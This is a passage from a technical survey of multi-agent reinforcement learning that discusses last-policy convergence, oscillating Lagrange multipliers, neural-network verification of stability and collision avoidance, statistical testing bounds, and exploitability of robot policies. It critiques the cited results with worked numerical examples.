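In the circling game, the gradient keeps changing direction, and the extrapolation predicts the change. With a step size of 0.1, the distance to the equilibrium again shrinks to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps, this time with the costs unchanged.

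Two-timescale updates let one agent learn much faster than the other, so that the slower agent faces an opponent that has nearly finished responding. They cannot help in the pure circling game, where the eigenvalues are purely imaginary ($\pm i\sqrt{\tau}$) for every learning-rate ratio $\tau$, but they can help when the costs also have some curvature. In a zero-sum example with two parameters per agent and mostly rotational dynamics, Chasnov and colleagues found that training converged fastest when one agent learned about 28 times as fast as the other.

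### The average policy and the last policy

Many convergence theorems for zero-sum games concern the average of all policies visited during training. In the circling game, adding up the updates shows that the average of the parameters over $T$ steps lies at a distance of exactly

$$\frac{\lVert z_T - z_0\rVert}{\gamma T}, \qquad z = (x, y),$$

from the origin. Starting from $(1, 0)$ with steps of 0.1, the last policies after 100 steps are 1.64 away from the equilibrium, while the average is only 0.26 away. With steps of 0.01 and 10,000 updates, the last policies are about 1.65 away and the average at most 0.03. The average improves although the policies themselves get worse.

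The average of the policies from training is hard to use with neural networks, because averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour. If one network steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, a network with their averaged weights will not necessarily choose each direction half the time. The theorems apply to a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and draws one at random for each episode. Engineers usually deploy only the last network. If the policies kept cycling during training, an opponent that can observe this network may find a profitable response to it, even though the mixture would have left little to exploit.

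Convergence of the last policy, called last-iterate convergence, is therefore the property that matters for deployment. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies it for agents that observe only the outcomes of the actions they take. It cites an earlier result by Golowich and colleagues that the last policy can converge more slowly than the average policy in smooth zero-sum problems where each agent's own loss is convex. A guarantee for the deployed policy may therefore require more training than one for the average.

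### A multiplier is one more player

A Lagrange multiplier adds a competing learner even when there is only one agent. Suppose a robot drives fast through a crossing with probability $p$. A fast crossing earns 1 and has a safety cost of 1, and the expected cost may be at most 1/2. The policy raises $p - \lambda(p - \tfrac12)$, while the multiplier rises when the robot exceeds the limit:

$$\dot p = 1 - \lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = p - \tfrac12.$$

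The solution is $p = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 1$, and deviations from it follow the equations of the circling game. While the multiplier is low, the robot learns to drive fast and exceeds the limit. These violations raise the multiplier, which stays high for a while after the robot has become safe. The high multiplier pushes the robot to drive slower than necessary. The multiplier then falls, and the cycle repeats.

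If $p$ initially swings between 0.3 and 0.7, steps of 0.1 widen the range to about 0.17 to 0.83 within 100 updates. The average of $p$ over a lap is close to 1/2, which meets the limit, but about half of the policies in the lap violate it, so whether the deployed robot is safe depends on when training stops.

If the policy fully optimizes against each multiplier, it jumps between extremes, as in the counterexample of Alatur and colleagues. With $\lambda$ starting at 0.95 and a multiplier step of 0.2, the best policy is $p = 1$, which raises $\lambda$ to 1.05. The best policy is then $p = 0$, which returns $\lambda$ to 0.95. Successive policies alternate between twice the permitted cost and zero cost, although their average cost is exactly at the limit.

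Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that a mixture policy satisfies the constraints only in expectation over the random draw, and any single policy in it may violate them badly. Redrawing before every episode keeps the long-run average within the limit, but a robot that draws one policy and uses it for a year may be unsafe all year. Averaging does not help with state-wise safety, because a mixture is safe only if every policy it can draw is safe.

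### Zero-sum games with a shared constraint

In *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) study a game in which one player tries to maximize a reward and the other to minimize it, and the reward depends on both players. Both also use a resource, and their combined expected use per episode may be at most $b$. The paper's target is a constrained Nash equilibrium, the form that a generalized Nash equilibrium takes in this game.

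Each player starts with rough estimates of how its own state responds to its actions. In every episode, the algorithm considers all transition probabilities consistent with the data so far. It then updates both players' policies using the reward and a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of resource used, and raises $\lambda$ if their combined use exceeded the budget $b$. Both players face the same penalty rate, so both are supposed to give up reward when they exceed the budget together. A real opponent might prefer to use up the budget to restrict its rival.

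After $T$ episodes, the theorem bounds both the regret and the total violation by

$$\tilde O\Big((|X| + |Y|)\,L\,\sqrt{T(|A| + |B|)}\Big),$$

where $|X|$ and $|Y|$ count the players' states, $|A|$ and $|B|$ their actions, and $L$ is the length of an episode. The notation $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Per episode, the bound falls as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. The rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but the resource use must follow a fixed random pattern, and some joint policy must satisfy the limit with room to spare.

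The model is of limited use for physical safety because each player's state evolves independently of the other's, so one vehicle cannot block or push another. The constraint is also a sum of two amounts, each of which depends on only one player's state and action, so it can represent a shared energy budget but not a collision.

The performance measures also allow the policies to oscillate. The violation is the positive part of a sum over all episodes, so safe and unsafe episodes can cancel. If the limit is $b = 10$ and the players alternately use 12 and 8, the total violation after any even number of episodes is zero, although half of the episodes exceed the limit. The regret measures each player's policies only against the other player's equilibrium policy. In the circling game, it would be zero no matter how the players moved, because $x \cdot 0 = 0 \cdot y = 0$. The theorem from Ding and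 colleagues therefore applies to performance over the whole run and does not show that the last pair of policies is safe or near an equilibrium.

### Making the last policy safe

The remedies for circling also work for the multiplier. Subtracting $\varepsilon\lambda$ from its rate of change damps it, and *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* does this with a weight $\varepsilon$ that varies over time. In the power-supply example of the previous section, a constant weight makes the oscillation of price and power die out, but agent 2 settles at a draw of $1 + 2\varepsilon$, which exceeds the limit of 1 by 10% when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. To keep the draw within the limit, the weight has to fade to zero or the designer has to tighten the limit in advance.

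An augmented Lagrangian adds a penalty on the squared violation, which damps the policy instead of the multiplier. For the robot at the crossing, the policy's dynamics become $\dot p = 1 - \lambda - \rho(p - \tfrac12)$, with a penalty weight $\rho > 0$. The oscillation again dies out, and the solution doesn't move because the extra term is zero at $p = 1/2$. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this classic method to prove last-policy convergence for one agent.

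Entropy regularization rewards the policy for randomness and so prevents it from jumping between extremes. With entropy weight $w$, the robot's best response to the multiplier is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 1)/w}},$$

which changes smoothly with $\lambda$. Near the solution, each multiplier step of 0.2 multiplies the error in $\lambda$ by $1 - 0.05/w$. With $w = 0.1$ the error halves each time. With $w = 0.02$ the factor is $-1.5$, and the policy continues to alternate between safe and unsafe.

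Lu and colleagues build on this idea in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. One version of their method nearly solves the regularized problem for each multiplier before updating the multiplier. For finitely many states and actions, its last policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the goal after about $1/\epsilon^2$ policy-gradient evaluations. A simpler version makes only one policy update per multiplier step and needs about $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ evaluations, provided that it solves the first regularized problem accurately. In a test with two actions and a constraint, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while theirs converged to the optimum with no remaining constraint violation.

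Earlier last-policy guarantees often assumed that training episodes can start in every state, which is hard to arrange with real robots. The new analysis doesn't need this assumption. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies the same problem for agents that learn while operating, and ReLOAD, a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues, approaches it with optimistic updates.

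All these guarantees for constrained Markov decision processes concern a single agent and limits on expected cost. The proof for the entropy-regularized method relies on each multiplier having exactly one best policy. If several agents have conflicting rewards, fixing the multiplier produces a game instead of an optimization problem, and that game may have several equilibria or none that learning reaches. Two-player zero-sum games are the most promising case for an extension, because entropy regularization gives them a unique equilibrium as well. Even there, the multiplier would have to change slowly enough for both players to adapt.

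## How are stability and safety checked in a trained cooperative system?

Most guarantees for cooperating agents assume something that a trained network only approximates, such as an exact barrier function or exact policy updates, so the finished joint policy still has to be checked. The weights stay fixed during the check, which tests the closed-loop system.

### What a check has to establish

| Claim about the closed loop | Condition to check |
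|---|---|
| The desired state $x^*$ is an equilibrium | $f(x^*, \pi(x^*)) = x^*$ |
| It attracts every start in a set $R$ | $V$ decreases on $R$ except at $x^*$, and $R$ is a bounded sublevel set of $V$ |
| The agents stay safe | A forward invariant set contains all starts and no unsafe state |
| The agents do not settle elsewhere | No other resting point or cycle in the operating range attracts |

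The first condition concerns only the state $x^*$, so the designer can check it by evaluating the policy once. A network's output at $x^*$ is usually slightly wrong, but the designer can fix this by subtracting the error at $x^*$ from the output at every state.

Even if $V$ decreases throughout a box, the box need not be a region of attraction, because a trajectory can leave through a side while $V$ falls. The argument works only for sublevel sets of $V$ that fit inside the box. For $V = \lVert x \rVert^2$ and a box that extends from $-1$ to $1$ in every direction, the largest such set with two state variables is a disc that fills 79% of the box. With four agents and eight state variables, it is a ball that fills only 1.6%.

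Compositional verification can do better by proving a property of each agent under an assumption about its neighbours and then combining the results. If each of the four agents keeps $V_i \le 1$ as long as the others do, the proven set is a product of four discs, which fills 38% of the box.

A verified Lyapunov function also shows that the fourth condition holds inside $R$. $V$ cannot change at a resting point and must return to its old value around a cycle, so strict decrease rules out both. Outside $R$, an engineer can search for joint states where $f(x, \pi(x)) = x$ and use the eigenvalues of the linearized closed loop to check whether they attract nearby states. The search may miss some of these resting points.

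### What simulation can refute and what it cannot prove

One simulated collision is enough to show that a system violates state-wise safety, at least in the simulator's model. A simulation can also disprove convergence if the closed loop is deterministic, because a run that returns exactly to an earlier joint state will repeat forever. Successful runs cannot prove either property, because infinitely many starting states remain untested.

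Successful runs put an upper bound on the failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, which is called the rule of three. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. With one failure in 3,000 runs, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

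The bound applies only to the distribution of starts and disturbances used in the test. The swapping robots with equal gains get stuck only if they meet exactly head-on, which has probability zero for random starts in an open plane, but they often meet that way in a warehouse whose aisles line them up. The bound also applies per team run, so 3,000 runs with ten robots count as 3,000 samples, not 30,000. If the engineers retrain the policy after a failure, the count starts again from zero.

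A failure rate of 0.1% may also be too high, because a fleet that performs 100,000 tasks a day would fail 100 times a day. To bound the rate at one in a million, testers would need three million runs without a failure.

Garg and colleagues also review methods that search for bad starts instead of drawing starts at random. These methods find failures faster, but the rule of three does not apply to their results because the starts are not a random sample.

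### Bounding what a network can do

A proof has to cover every state in a region at once. Bound propagation does this by passing a whole range of inputs through the network, layer by layer. Suppose the spacing error between two robots follows $e_{t+1} = e_t + 0.5\,\pi(e_t)$, and the trained network has two neurons:

$$\pi(e) = -\max(0, e) + \max(0, -e).$$

This simplifies to $-e$, so the closed loop halves the error at every step. The task is to prove, without using that simplification, that an error between $-1$ and 1 stays in that range.

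The simplest method computes one interval per neuron. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the network's output $\pi$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and the next error lies between $-1.5$ and $1.5$. The proof fails because the intervals do not capture how $\pi$ depends on the error $e$. They include the case where $e = 1$ and $\pi = 1$, although the network outputs $-1$ when $e = 1$.

Linear relaxation keeps the dependence on $e$ by bounding each neuron's output between two straight lines. On this range, $\max(0, e)$ lies between $e/2$ and $(e+1)/2$, and $\max(0,-e)$ lies between $-e/2$ and $(1-e)/2$. The network's output therefore lies between $-e - 0.5$ and $-e + 0.5$, so the next error lies between $-0.75$ and $0.75$. This proves the claim, although the next error's true range is only $-0.5$ to $0.5$.

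Verifiers of this kind are sound but incomplete, so any property they prove is true, but they may fail to prove a true property. Splitting the range at $e = 0$ would make the bounds exact here, because each neuron is linear on each half.

Exact methods consider whether each neuron is on or off. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) notes that one can encode the exact problem for networks of such neurons as a mixed-integer program, but that solving it often takes too long. With 100 neurons there are about $10^{30}$ on–off combinations, although a good solver can exclude most of them early.

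### Training against counterexamples

A satisfiability solver can check the condition by searching the region for a state that violates it, such as one where $V$ does not decrease. The solver either returns such a state or proves that none exists.

This suggests a training loop, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Train the certificate, and possibly the policy, on sampled states.
2. Ask the verifier for a state that violates a condition.
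3. If it finds one, add that state and some similar ones to the training data and return to step 1.
4. If it proves that none exists, stop.

Abate (2025) likewise writes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that samples are enough to train a certificate, but the solver that generalizes it to all states needs full knowledge of the model. A simulator that can only be run is therefore not enough for step 4. The loop of training and checking may also never end, and failure to find a certificate does not show that the closed-loop system is unstable.

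### Network verification for teams

In their 2023 survey, Garg and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet applied neural network verification to multi-agent systems. The verification problem is NP-complete, and they considered it generally intractable for networks with more than a few hundred neurons. Verification tools also could not handle graph neural networks, which many multi-agent methods use.

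Several groups have since verified learned policies for teams. One approach, introduced for a single agent in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), works backwards from a collision. It uses linear bounds on the policy network's output to enclose all states from which the policy could drive the system into a given set of states. Suppose a gap below 1 m counts as a collision and the policy closes the gap by 0.3 m per step, but the bounds show only that it closes by at most 0.5 m. The method then flags every gap below 6 m as a possible collision within ten steps, although only gaps below 4 m lead to one. It may raise false alarms, but it misses no collision within those ten steps.

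Working forwards can fail near obstacles because, if some starting positions lead past an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a single box around all the future positions also covers the obstacle. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (2024) extends the backward method to several agents by using their relative states, and it allows for uncertainty in the measured states. It computes the sets in advance and uses them to guarantee safety in real time.

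These methods check collision avoidance. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, try to verify convergence as well.

### A Lyapunov and a barrier function for each agent

In a reach-while-avoid task, every agent must reach its goal set and stay there, and must never enter its unsafe set. Zhou and colleagues give each agent a Lyapunov function $V_i$ of its own state and a barrier function $h_i$ of its own state and those of its nearest neighbours within sensing range. All of these are neural networks. With $\mathcal{N}_i(x)$ for agent $i$ and its current neighbours, the conditions are

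$$\dot V_i \le \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i(x)} \lambda_{ij} V_j, \qquad \dot h_i \ge \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i(x)} \mu_{ij} h_j.$$

The coefficients $\lambda_{ij}$ must be non-negative for $j \neq i$. As with other vector Lyapunov functions, they form a comparison matrix, whose eigenvalues must all have negative real parts. There are then positive weights for which the weighted sum of the $V_i$ shrinks at a fixed rate. A single $V_i$ may still rise for a while, for example when one agent makes way for another.

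This shows that the agents converge, but the theorem states that they converge exponentially. Proving that would also require a lower bound on each $V_i$, such as a multiple of $\lVert x_i \rVert^2$, because a very flat $V_i$ can shrink exponentially while the state approaches its target slowly.

The barrier condition keeps every $h_i$ non-negative. When $h_i$ reaches zero, the other agents' terms are zero or positive, so $h_i$ cannot fall further. Cooperation helps less here than in the Lyapunov condition. Inside the safe set, a neighbour's term only makes the requirement on agent $i$ stricter, and the proof would also work with $\mu_{ij} = 0$ for all $j \neq i$.

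Training starts from an existing controller, and the loss penalizes deviations from it and violations of the conditions. The initial data contain 30,000 state pairs, and the method adds 20 noisy copies of each counterexample. The loop runs for at most 100 rounds, each with up to 50 passes through the data. Each verification query is small because it covers one agent and its neighbours.

### Margins for the time step and the model

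The verifier works with discrete time steps of length $T$ and with a learned model of the agents' motion, so both introduce errors. Zhou and colleagues compensate by requiring $V_i$ to fall faster than necessary, by a margin

$$e_i = \tfrac12 T\,(L_V L_x + L_{\dot V})\,M + L_V\,\hat\epsilon.$$

The constants $L_V$, $L_x$ and $L_{\dot V}$ bound how quickly $V_i$, the agent's motion and $\dot V_i$, respectively, change from one state to another. $M$ is the agent's top speed through its state space, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the largest model error. The barrier condition has a similar margin.

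The condition with this margin cannot hold at the target, because all the $V_j$ are zero there and $V_i$ would have to become negative. The condition also fails near the target. For example, one agent with $\dot x = -x$ and $V = x^2/2$ on the range $|x| \le 1$ has $L_V = L_x = M = 1$ and $L_{\dot V} = 2$. With $T = 0.05$, $\hat\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = -1$, the margin is 0.085 and the condition holds only for $|x| \ge 0.42$. With $T = 0.005$, it holds for $|x| \ge 0.19$. Such a check proves only practical stability, even though this agent converges to zero.

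The barrier conditions have a similar problem at the edge of the unsafe set. As printed, they require $h_i$ to be at least some positive constant everywhere outside the unsafe set and negative inside it, but a continuous function cannot jump between the two. A verifier that covered the whole domain would find counterexamples near the target and at this edge. A successful run must therefore leave out a neighbourhood of the target and a strip around the unsafe set, and Zhou and colleagues do not give the size of either.

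The printed margin is also too small for two reasons. First, its first term uses the agent's own top speed, but the proof requires the combined speed of the agent and its neighbours, which is twice as high for four equally fast robots. Second, $\hat\epsilon$ is the largest error at the grid points, and the model's error may be larger between them.

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a term for the states between grid points. This term grows with the grid spacing, so keeping it small takes a fine grid, which requires a lot of computation. With eight state variables and 20 values for each, the grid has 25.6 billion points.

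### The robot and platoon tests

One test used four simulated robots that can drive in any direction. The leader had to get past three round obstacles to a target at $(20, 0)$, with three followers in formation. Each robot could sense its surroundings within 2 m and drive at up to 1 m/s, and the time limit was 30 seconds. The initial controllers imitated a potential field, which pulls robots towards their goals and pushes them away from obstacles.

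Zhou and colleagues report that the trained team of robots reached its goals without collisions. They also compared three types of network for the certificates. The closest approach to an obstacle averaged 0.27 m with a graph neural network, and 0.11 m and 0.09 m with the other two. The smallest distance between robots was about 1.27 m with all three. They do not report how long verification took for the robots.

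The other test used a platoon of one leading vehicle and three followers, with controllers trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning. The leader's speed varied at random or followed recordings of real traffic. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if they kept their current speeds.

| Measure | Original controller | Separate certificates | Cooperative certificates |
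|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking error | 0.384 | 0.435 | 0.429 |
| Average time to collision | 27.4 | 24.0 | 27.9 |

Fine-tuning with cooperative certificates increased the tracking error by 12% and the average time to collision by 2%. Zhou and colleagues write that their method tracks significantly better than separate certificates, but the difference is only 1.4%, and they give no spread for either value. The average time to collision is also a weak measure of safety because a few near misses hardly change it.

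In the third comparison, training and verifying a platoon of three vehicles took about 37 minutes (2,223 seconds). The same process took two hours for six vehicles and did not finish for 30 or 300. Reusing the verified controllers and certificates from the platoon of three in the larger platoons required no further computation.

### Global convergence among obstacles

The robots' certificate is meant to prove both global convergence and safety. But its theorem assumes continuous feedback, which cannot guarantee both around static obstacles because of the topological limit. For example, if the leader starts on a circle of radius 50 m around the three obstacles, with the followers in formation beside it, the team cannot converge safely from at least one starting position on that circle.

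The conditions therefore cannot all hold everywhere in the safe region. Zhou and colleagues verify them on a bounded "operating domain" but do not give its numerical limits. Even a correct verification proves convergence only from starting states whose trajectories stay in that domain. The simplest way to guarantee this is to start in a sublevel set that fits inside the domain. On every circle wide enough for the whole formation, at least one starting state lies outside the proven set.

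From such starts, the team may stop, circle or collide. For a single robot in a round arena with three obstacles, the index rule implies at least three saddle points if every undesired equilibrium is a saddle or an attracting point. A useful verification report would state the domain, the largest sublevel set inside it and the result of a search for equilibria in the rest of the operating range.

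The platoon does not face this obstruction because its vehicles keep their order and the safe spacings form an interval without holes. The domain must still exclude some states. With brakes limited to 5 m/s², a follower closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle moving at constant speed needs 10 m to avoid hitting it. If the designer counts only collisions as unsafe, the conditions require a positive $h_i$ at a spacing of 5 m, even though no policy can prevent a collision from there at that closing speed.

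### From three vehicles to three hundred

The reuse theorem requires each agent in the new system to correspond to a different agent in the verified system, with the same dynamics and the same neighbourhood. The new system therefore cannot have more agents than the verified one. As printed, the theorem covers going from 300 vehicles to three but not from three to 300.

Letting several new vehicles correspond to the same old one would not be enough. Suppose each vehicle's Lyapunov function satisfies

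$$\dot V_i \le -1.5\,V_i + V_{i-1} + V_{i+1},$$

with the missing neighbour's term left out at either end. For three vehicles, the largest eigenvalue of the comparison matrix is $-0.09$, so the test succeeds. For four it is $+0.12$, and the test fails although every vehicle satisfies the same local inequality as before.

Zhou and colleagues' 2025 paper on string stability uses a condition that does not depend on the number of agents. In discrete time, it requires

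$$V_i(x_{i,k+1}) \le \sum_j \gamma_{ij} V_j(x_{j,k}) + \psi\,|d_{i,k}|, \qquad \sum_j \gamma_{ij} \le 1 - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $d$ is the disturbance and all $\gamma_{ij}$ are non-negative. The largest $V_i$ in the team then shrinks by a factor of at least $1 - \varepsilon$ per step, apart from the disturbance, whether there are three agents or 300. If a vehicle's own coefficient is 0.5 and each of its two neighbours contributes 0.2, an initial error in $V$ falls to a tenth within 22 steps in a platoon of any length.

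The same paper proves that one can add agents without rechecking the existing ones, provided that the existing agents do not react to the new ones. A platoon in which each vehicle responds only to the one ahead meets this requirement when new vehicles join at the back. If the existing vehicles also respond to those behind them, their conditions need rechecking.

Verifying agents in pairs can miss conflicts among more than two of them. Suppose a robot stands in a corridor while two others approach from opposite ends. Each pair is safe if the middle robot backs away, but it cannot back away from both. Garg and colleagues say that pairwise verification has to account for such conflicts. They also cite results in which controllers that considered only pairs completed fewer tasks than a centralized one.

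Another way to scale to larger systems is to certify only a small set of states and check the others by simulation. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) do this for a single agent in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that a controller can keep the agent in a small base set, then train a backup policy to bring it there. A state counts as safe if a simulation of the backup policy from that state reaches the base set within a fixed time without violating a safety constraint. A projection layer changes the main policy's actions so that the backup policy can still return the agent to the base set.

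For a car that brakes at 2 m/s², the base set could be all states in which the car is stopped. At 10 m/s and 30 m from an obstacle, the car needs five seconds to stop, so the method would reject this safe state if it simulated only four seconds. The backup policy needs no proof, because the method checks in each simulation whether it works. In tests with up to ten state variables, the method was safe in every run, but it requires known, deterministic dynamics. A team version would have to simulate all the agents together and rely on each one to follow its backup policy when necessary.

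### Changing neighbours

A team's communication network changes as agents move, but in the Lyapunov condition, a single comparison matrix containing every possible link covers all the networks that can occur. This is because every neighbour's term is non-negative, so the sum over the current neighbours is never larger than the sum over all possible neighbours.

The barrier function is harder to check because its input includes the neighbours' states. Zhou and colleagues fill the places of absent neighbours with a constant. When a robot comes within 2 m, its state replaces the constant, and $h_i$ may jump from positive to negative even though no robot has moved suddenly. A condition on $\dot h_i$ does not limit such jumps. GCBF+ avoids them by requiring a neighbour's influence to fade to zero at the edge of sensing range.

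Cao and Furieri's stabilizing policies do not need a new stability check when a link between agents is added, because their guarantee does not depend on which agents are connected.

### Late messages

Zhou and colleagues leave communication delays to future work. A certificate that ignores delay can be valid for the model and wrong for the machines. Suppose an agent corrects its error using information that is $\tau$ seconds old:

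$$\dot e(t) = -k\,e(t - \tau).$$

This is stable for every $k > 0$ when there is no delay, and a larger $k$ looks better. With a delay of $\tau$ seconds, it is stable only if $k\tau < \pi/2$, so at a delay of half a second, $k = 2$ is stable and $k = 4$ is not.

A verifier can include a fixed delay by treating past states as part of the current state. With steps of 0.05 seconds, a half-second delay adds ten past states per neighbour. If each robot has three state variables, that adds 30 numbers per neighbour, which makes verification much harder.

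Field tests indicate what delays are realistic. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) ran a collision check on board small outdoor drones in 140 vehicle flights, including six flights of an eight-drone swarm. Each drone repeatedly computes a box containing every state it could reach in the next few seconds and broadcasts the box to the others. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it takes avoiding action.

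Checking the next four seconds took about 500 to 520 milliseconds on average, including 300 to 500 milliseconds for the broadcast. Two drones flying toward each other, each at 5 m/s, get 5 m closer in half a second. The drones discard boxes that arrive too late, so they don't act on old data, but they also can't check against the sender until its next message arrives.

More computing time made the boxes smaller. In one example, a one-millisecond limit produced a false collision warning that disappeared with a 50-millisecond limit. The check uses a simple motion model and does not analyse a trained policy, so it complements verification before deployment. Outdoor tests are rare. Of 330 recent papers on multi-robot systems that Phillips and colleagues surveyed, 8% included outdoor experiments and 1% used more than three drones outdoors.

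### Stability from a finite number of runs

Formal verification needs a model. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to do without one by deriving a probability of stability from recorded runs of a single agent. Let $c(s)$ be the squared distance from the target, capped at $\bar c$, and let $L$ be a candidate Lyapunov function with $\alpha_1 c \le L \le \alpha_2 c$. From $M$ runs of $T$ steps, they compute the average of

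$$\Delta L = L(s_{t+1}) - L(s_t) + \alpha_3\,c(s_t).$$

If this average is at most $-\varepsilon$ and the runs are long enough, the theorem states that the system is mean-square stable with a probability of at least

$$1 - \exp\left(-2M\left(\frac{\varepsilon - 2 b_1 T^{\gamma-1}}{b_2}\right)^2\right),$$

where $b_1 = (\alpha_2 + \alpha_3)\bar c$ and $b_2 = (2\alpha_2 + \alpha_3)\bar c$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the distribution of states settles. "Long enough" means $\varepsilon \ge b_1 T^{\gamma - 1}$.

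No data can meet both requirements. The changes in $L$ over a run add up to its final value minus its initial value. Since $L$ is never negative and starts at no more than $\alpha_2 \bar c$, the average of $\Delta L$ cannot be below $-\alpha_2 \bar c/T$, so $\varepsilon$ is at most $\alpha_2\bar c/T$. The length requirement makes $\varepsilon$ at least $(\alpha_2 + \alpha_3)\,\bar c\,T^{\gamma-1}$, which is always larger than that upper limit. With the experiment's settings, the runs would need more than 150,000 steps, but they had 250.

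The learning algorithm may still be useful. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart while bringing the cart to a given position, the new algorithm stabilized both the pole and the cart from several starting points. Under the standard algorithm, the cart did not settle and the pole oscillated. This simulation result does not come with the stated probability.

A repaired theorem would need further changes for a team. Its assumption that the distribution of states settles would have to hold for the joint state under all the agents' policies. The independent samples would be runs of the whole team, since agents in the same run influence each other. If $L$ is a sum over agents, its range grows with their number, so ten agents need about 100 times as many runs as one for the same $\varepsilon$ and confidence. State-wise safety would need a separate check, because a falling average of $L$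 does not rule out a collision in one of the runs.

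## How are stability and safety checked when agents compete?

A certificate for a trained team covers the closed loop of one joint policy. A designer who controls every agent can keep that policy fixed after the check, but cannot fix an opponent's policy. Take again two coupled agents, whose errors now follow

$$\dot e_1 = -2e_1 + e_2, \qquad \dot e_2 = e_1 - k\,e_2,$$

where $k$ is the strength with which agent 2 corrects its own error. With $k = 2$, the earlier function $V = (e_1^2 + e_2^2)/2$ proves that the pair is stable. If the owner of agent 2 installs a gentler controller with $k = 0.4$, small errors double about every nine seconds, although agent 1 has not changed. The rate of change of $V$ depends on both policies, so the old proof no longer applies.

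A check for competing agents has to cover policies other than the current ones. Engineers can measure how much an agent would gain by switching policies, test whether their own agent stays safe whatever the others do, and work out which policies the agents could reach if they all keep learning.

### How much an agent could gain by deviating

The exploitability of a joint policy is the sum of what each agent could gain by switching to a best response, the policy that earns it the most while the others keep theirs:

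$$\sum_i \Big( \max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})} - V_i^{\pi} \Big).$$

Exploitability is the NashConv from the first section, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss scores $-1$, and both players choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who switches to always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, averaging 0.25 per round instead of 0. Either player could gain this much, so the exploitability, which is the sum of their possible gains, is 0.5. Some researchers divide the sum by the number of players and would report 0.25.

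For neural policies, the usual test is to freeze all agents except one and train a new agent in its place. The frozen agents are now part of the environment, so any single-agent algorithm will work. The result is only a lower bound on exploitability, because training may miss the best response. A high value proves that a policy is exploitable, but a low one may only mean that the new agent was weak. In the example, a tester who tried only rock and scissors would find no gain and report an exploitability of 0.

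In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report such a lower bound for two four-legged robots that race past each other to opposite ends of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their method, S2C, first trains a safety filter and then trains the racing policies with the filter switched on. They compared it with eight alternatives in simulation, using 3,900 games for each pair of methods. The strongest opponent's win rate against S2C was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. For the other methods, this gap was 54 to 75 points.

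The sampling error is small because so many games were played, but none of these opponents had trained against the finished S2C policies. An attacker trained against them might find a larger weakness.

### Which deviations count

When agents must follow safety rules, exploitability counts only the deviations those rules permit, as in a generalized Nash equilibrium. If both players in rock-paper-scissors always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 2. If a safety rule bans paper, rock is the best remaining choice and the exploitability is 0. That result assumes both players obey the rule, since a player who ignores it can win every round by playing paper against an opponent who keeps choosing rock.

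Wu and colleagues prove a theorem with the same restriction. They call an action safe if it keeps the player in its safe set whatever the opponent does, and they call a filter perfect if it replaces every unsafe action and no safe ones. Under perfect filters, a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium among safe policies in the original game. Otherwise, a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy. The filter would leave that policy's actions unchanged, so the player could make the same gain in the filtered game, which therefore would not be in equilibrium.

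Even with its trained filter, S2C broke a safety rule in 10% of the games in this test, and in 12% of the games in a version with an attacker and a defender. Wu and colleagues also added the filter to the other methods after training. In the symmetric race, this made them safer by up to 22 percentage points but hardly changed how often they won. In the attack-and-defence version, one method's win rate fell from 68% to 46% and its safety did not improve. Policies trained without the filter keep proposing actions that it overrides, so exploitability measured without the filter can be misleading for robots that will run with it.

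### Exact equilibria in small games

In a small finite game, dynamic programming can find a best response to the other agents' fixed policies, along with its exact value, so there is no need to train an attacker. Model checkers such as PRISM-games, which analyses stochastic games, can also compute an equilibrium of the game. The user supplies the states, actions, probabilities and a goal such as "score within 20 steps without a collision". The program then works backwards from the last step, solving a small matrix game at every state.

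As an example, let an attacker try to pass a defender on the left or the right, with both choosing at the same moment. If the defender picks the same side, the attack is blocked. If not, an attack on the left always scores, while one on the right scores half the time and otherwise ends the game. On the last attempt, the attacker's probabilities of scoring are:

| | Defender left | Defender right |
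|---|---|---|
| Attacker left | 0 | 1 |
| Attacker right | 0.5 | 0 |

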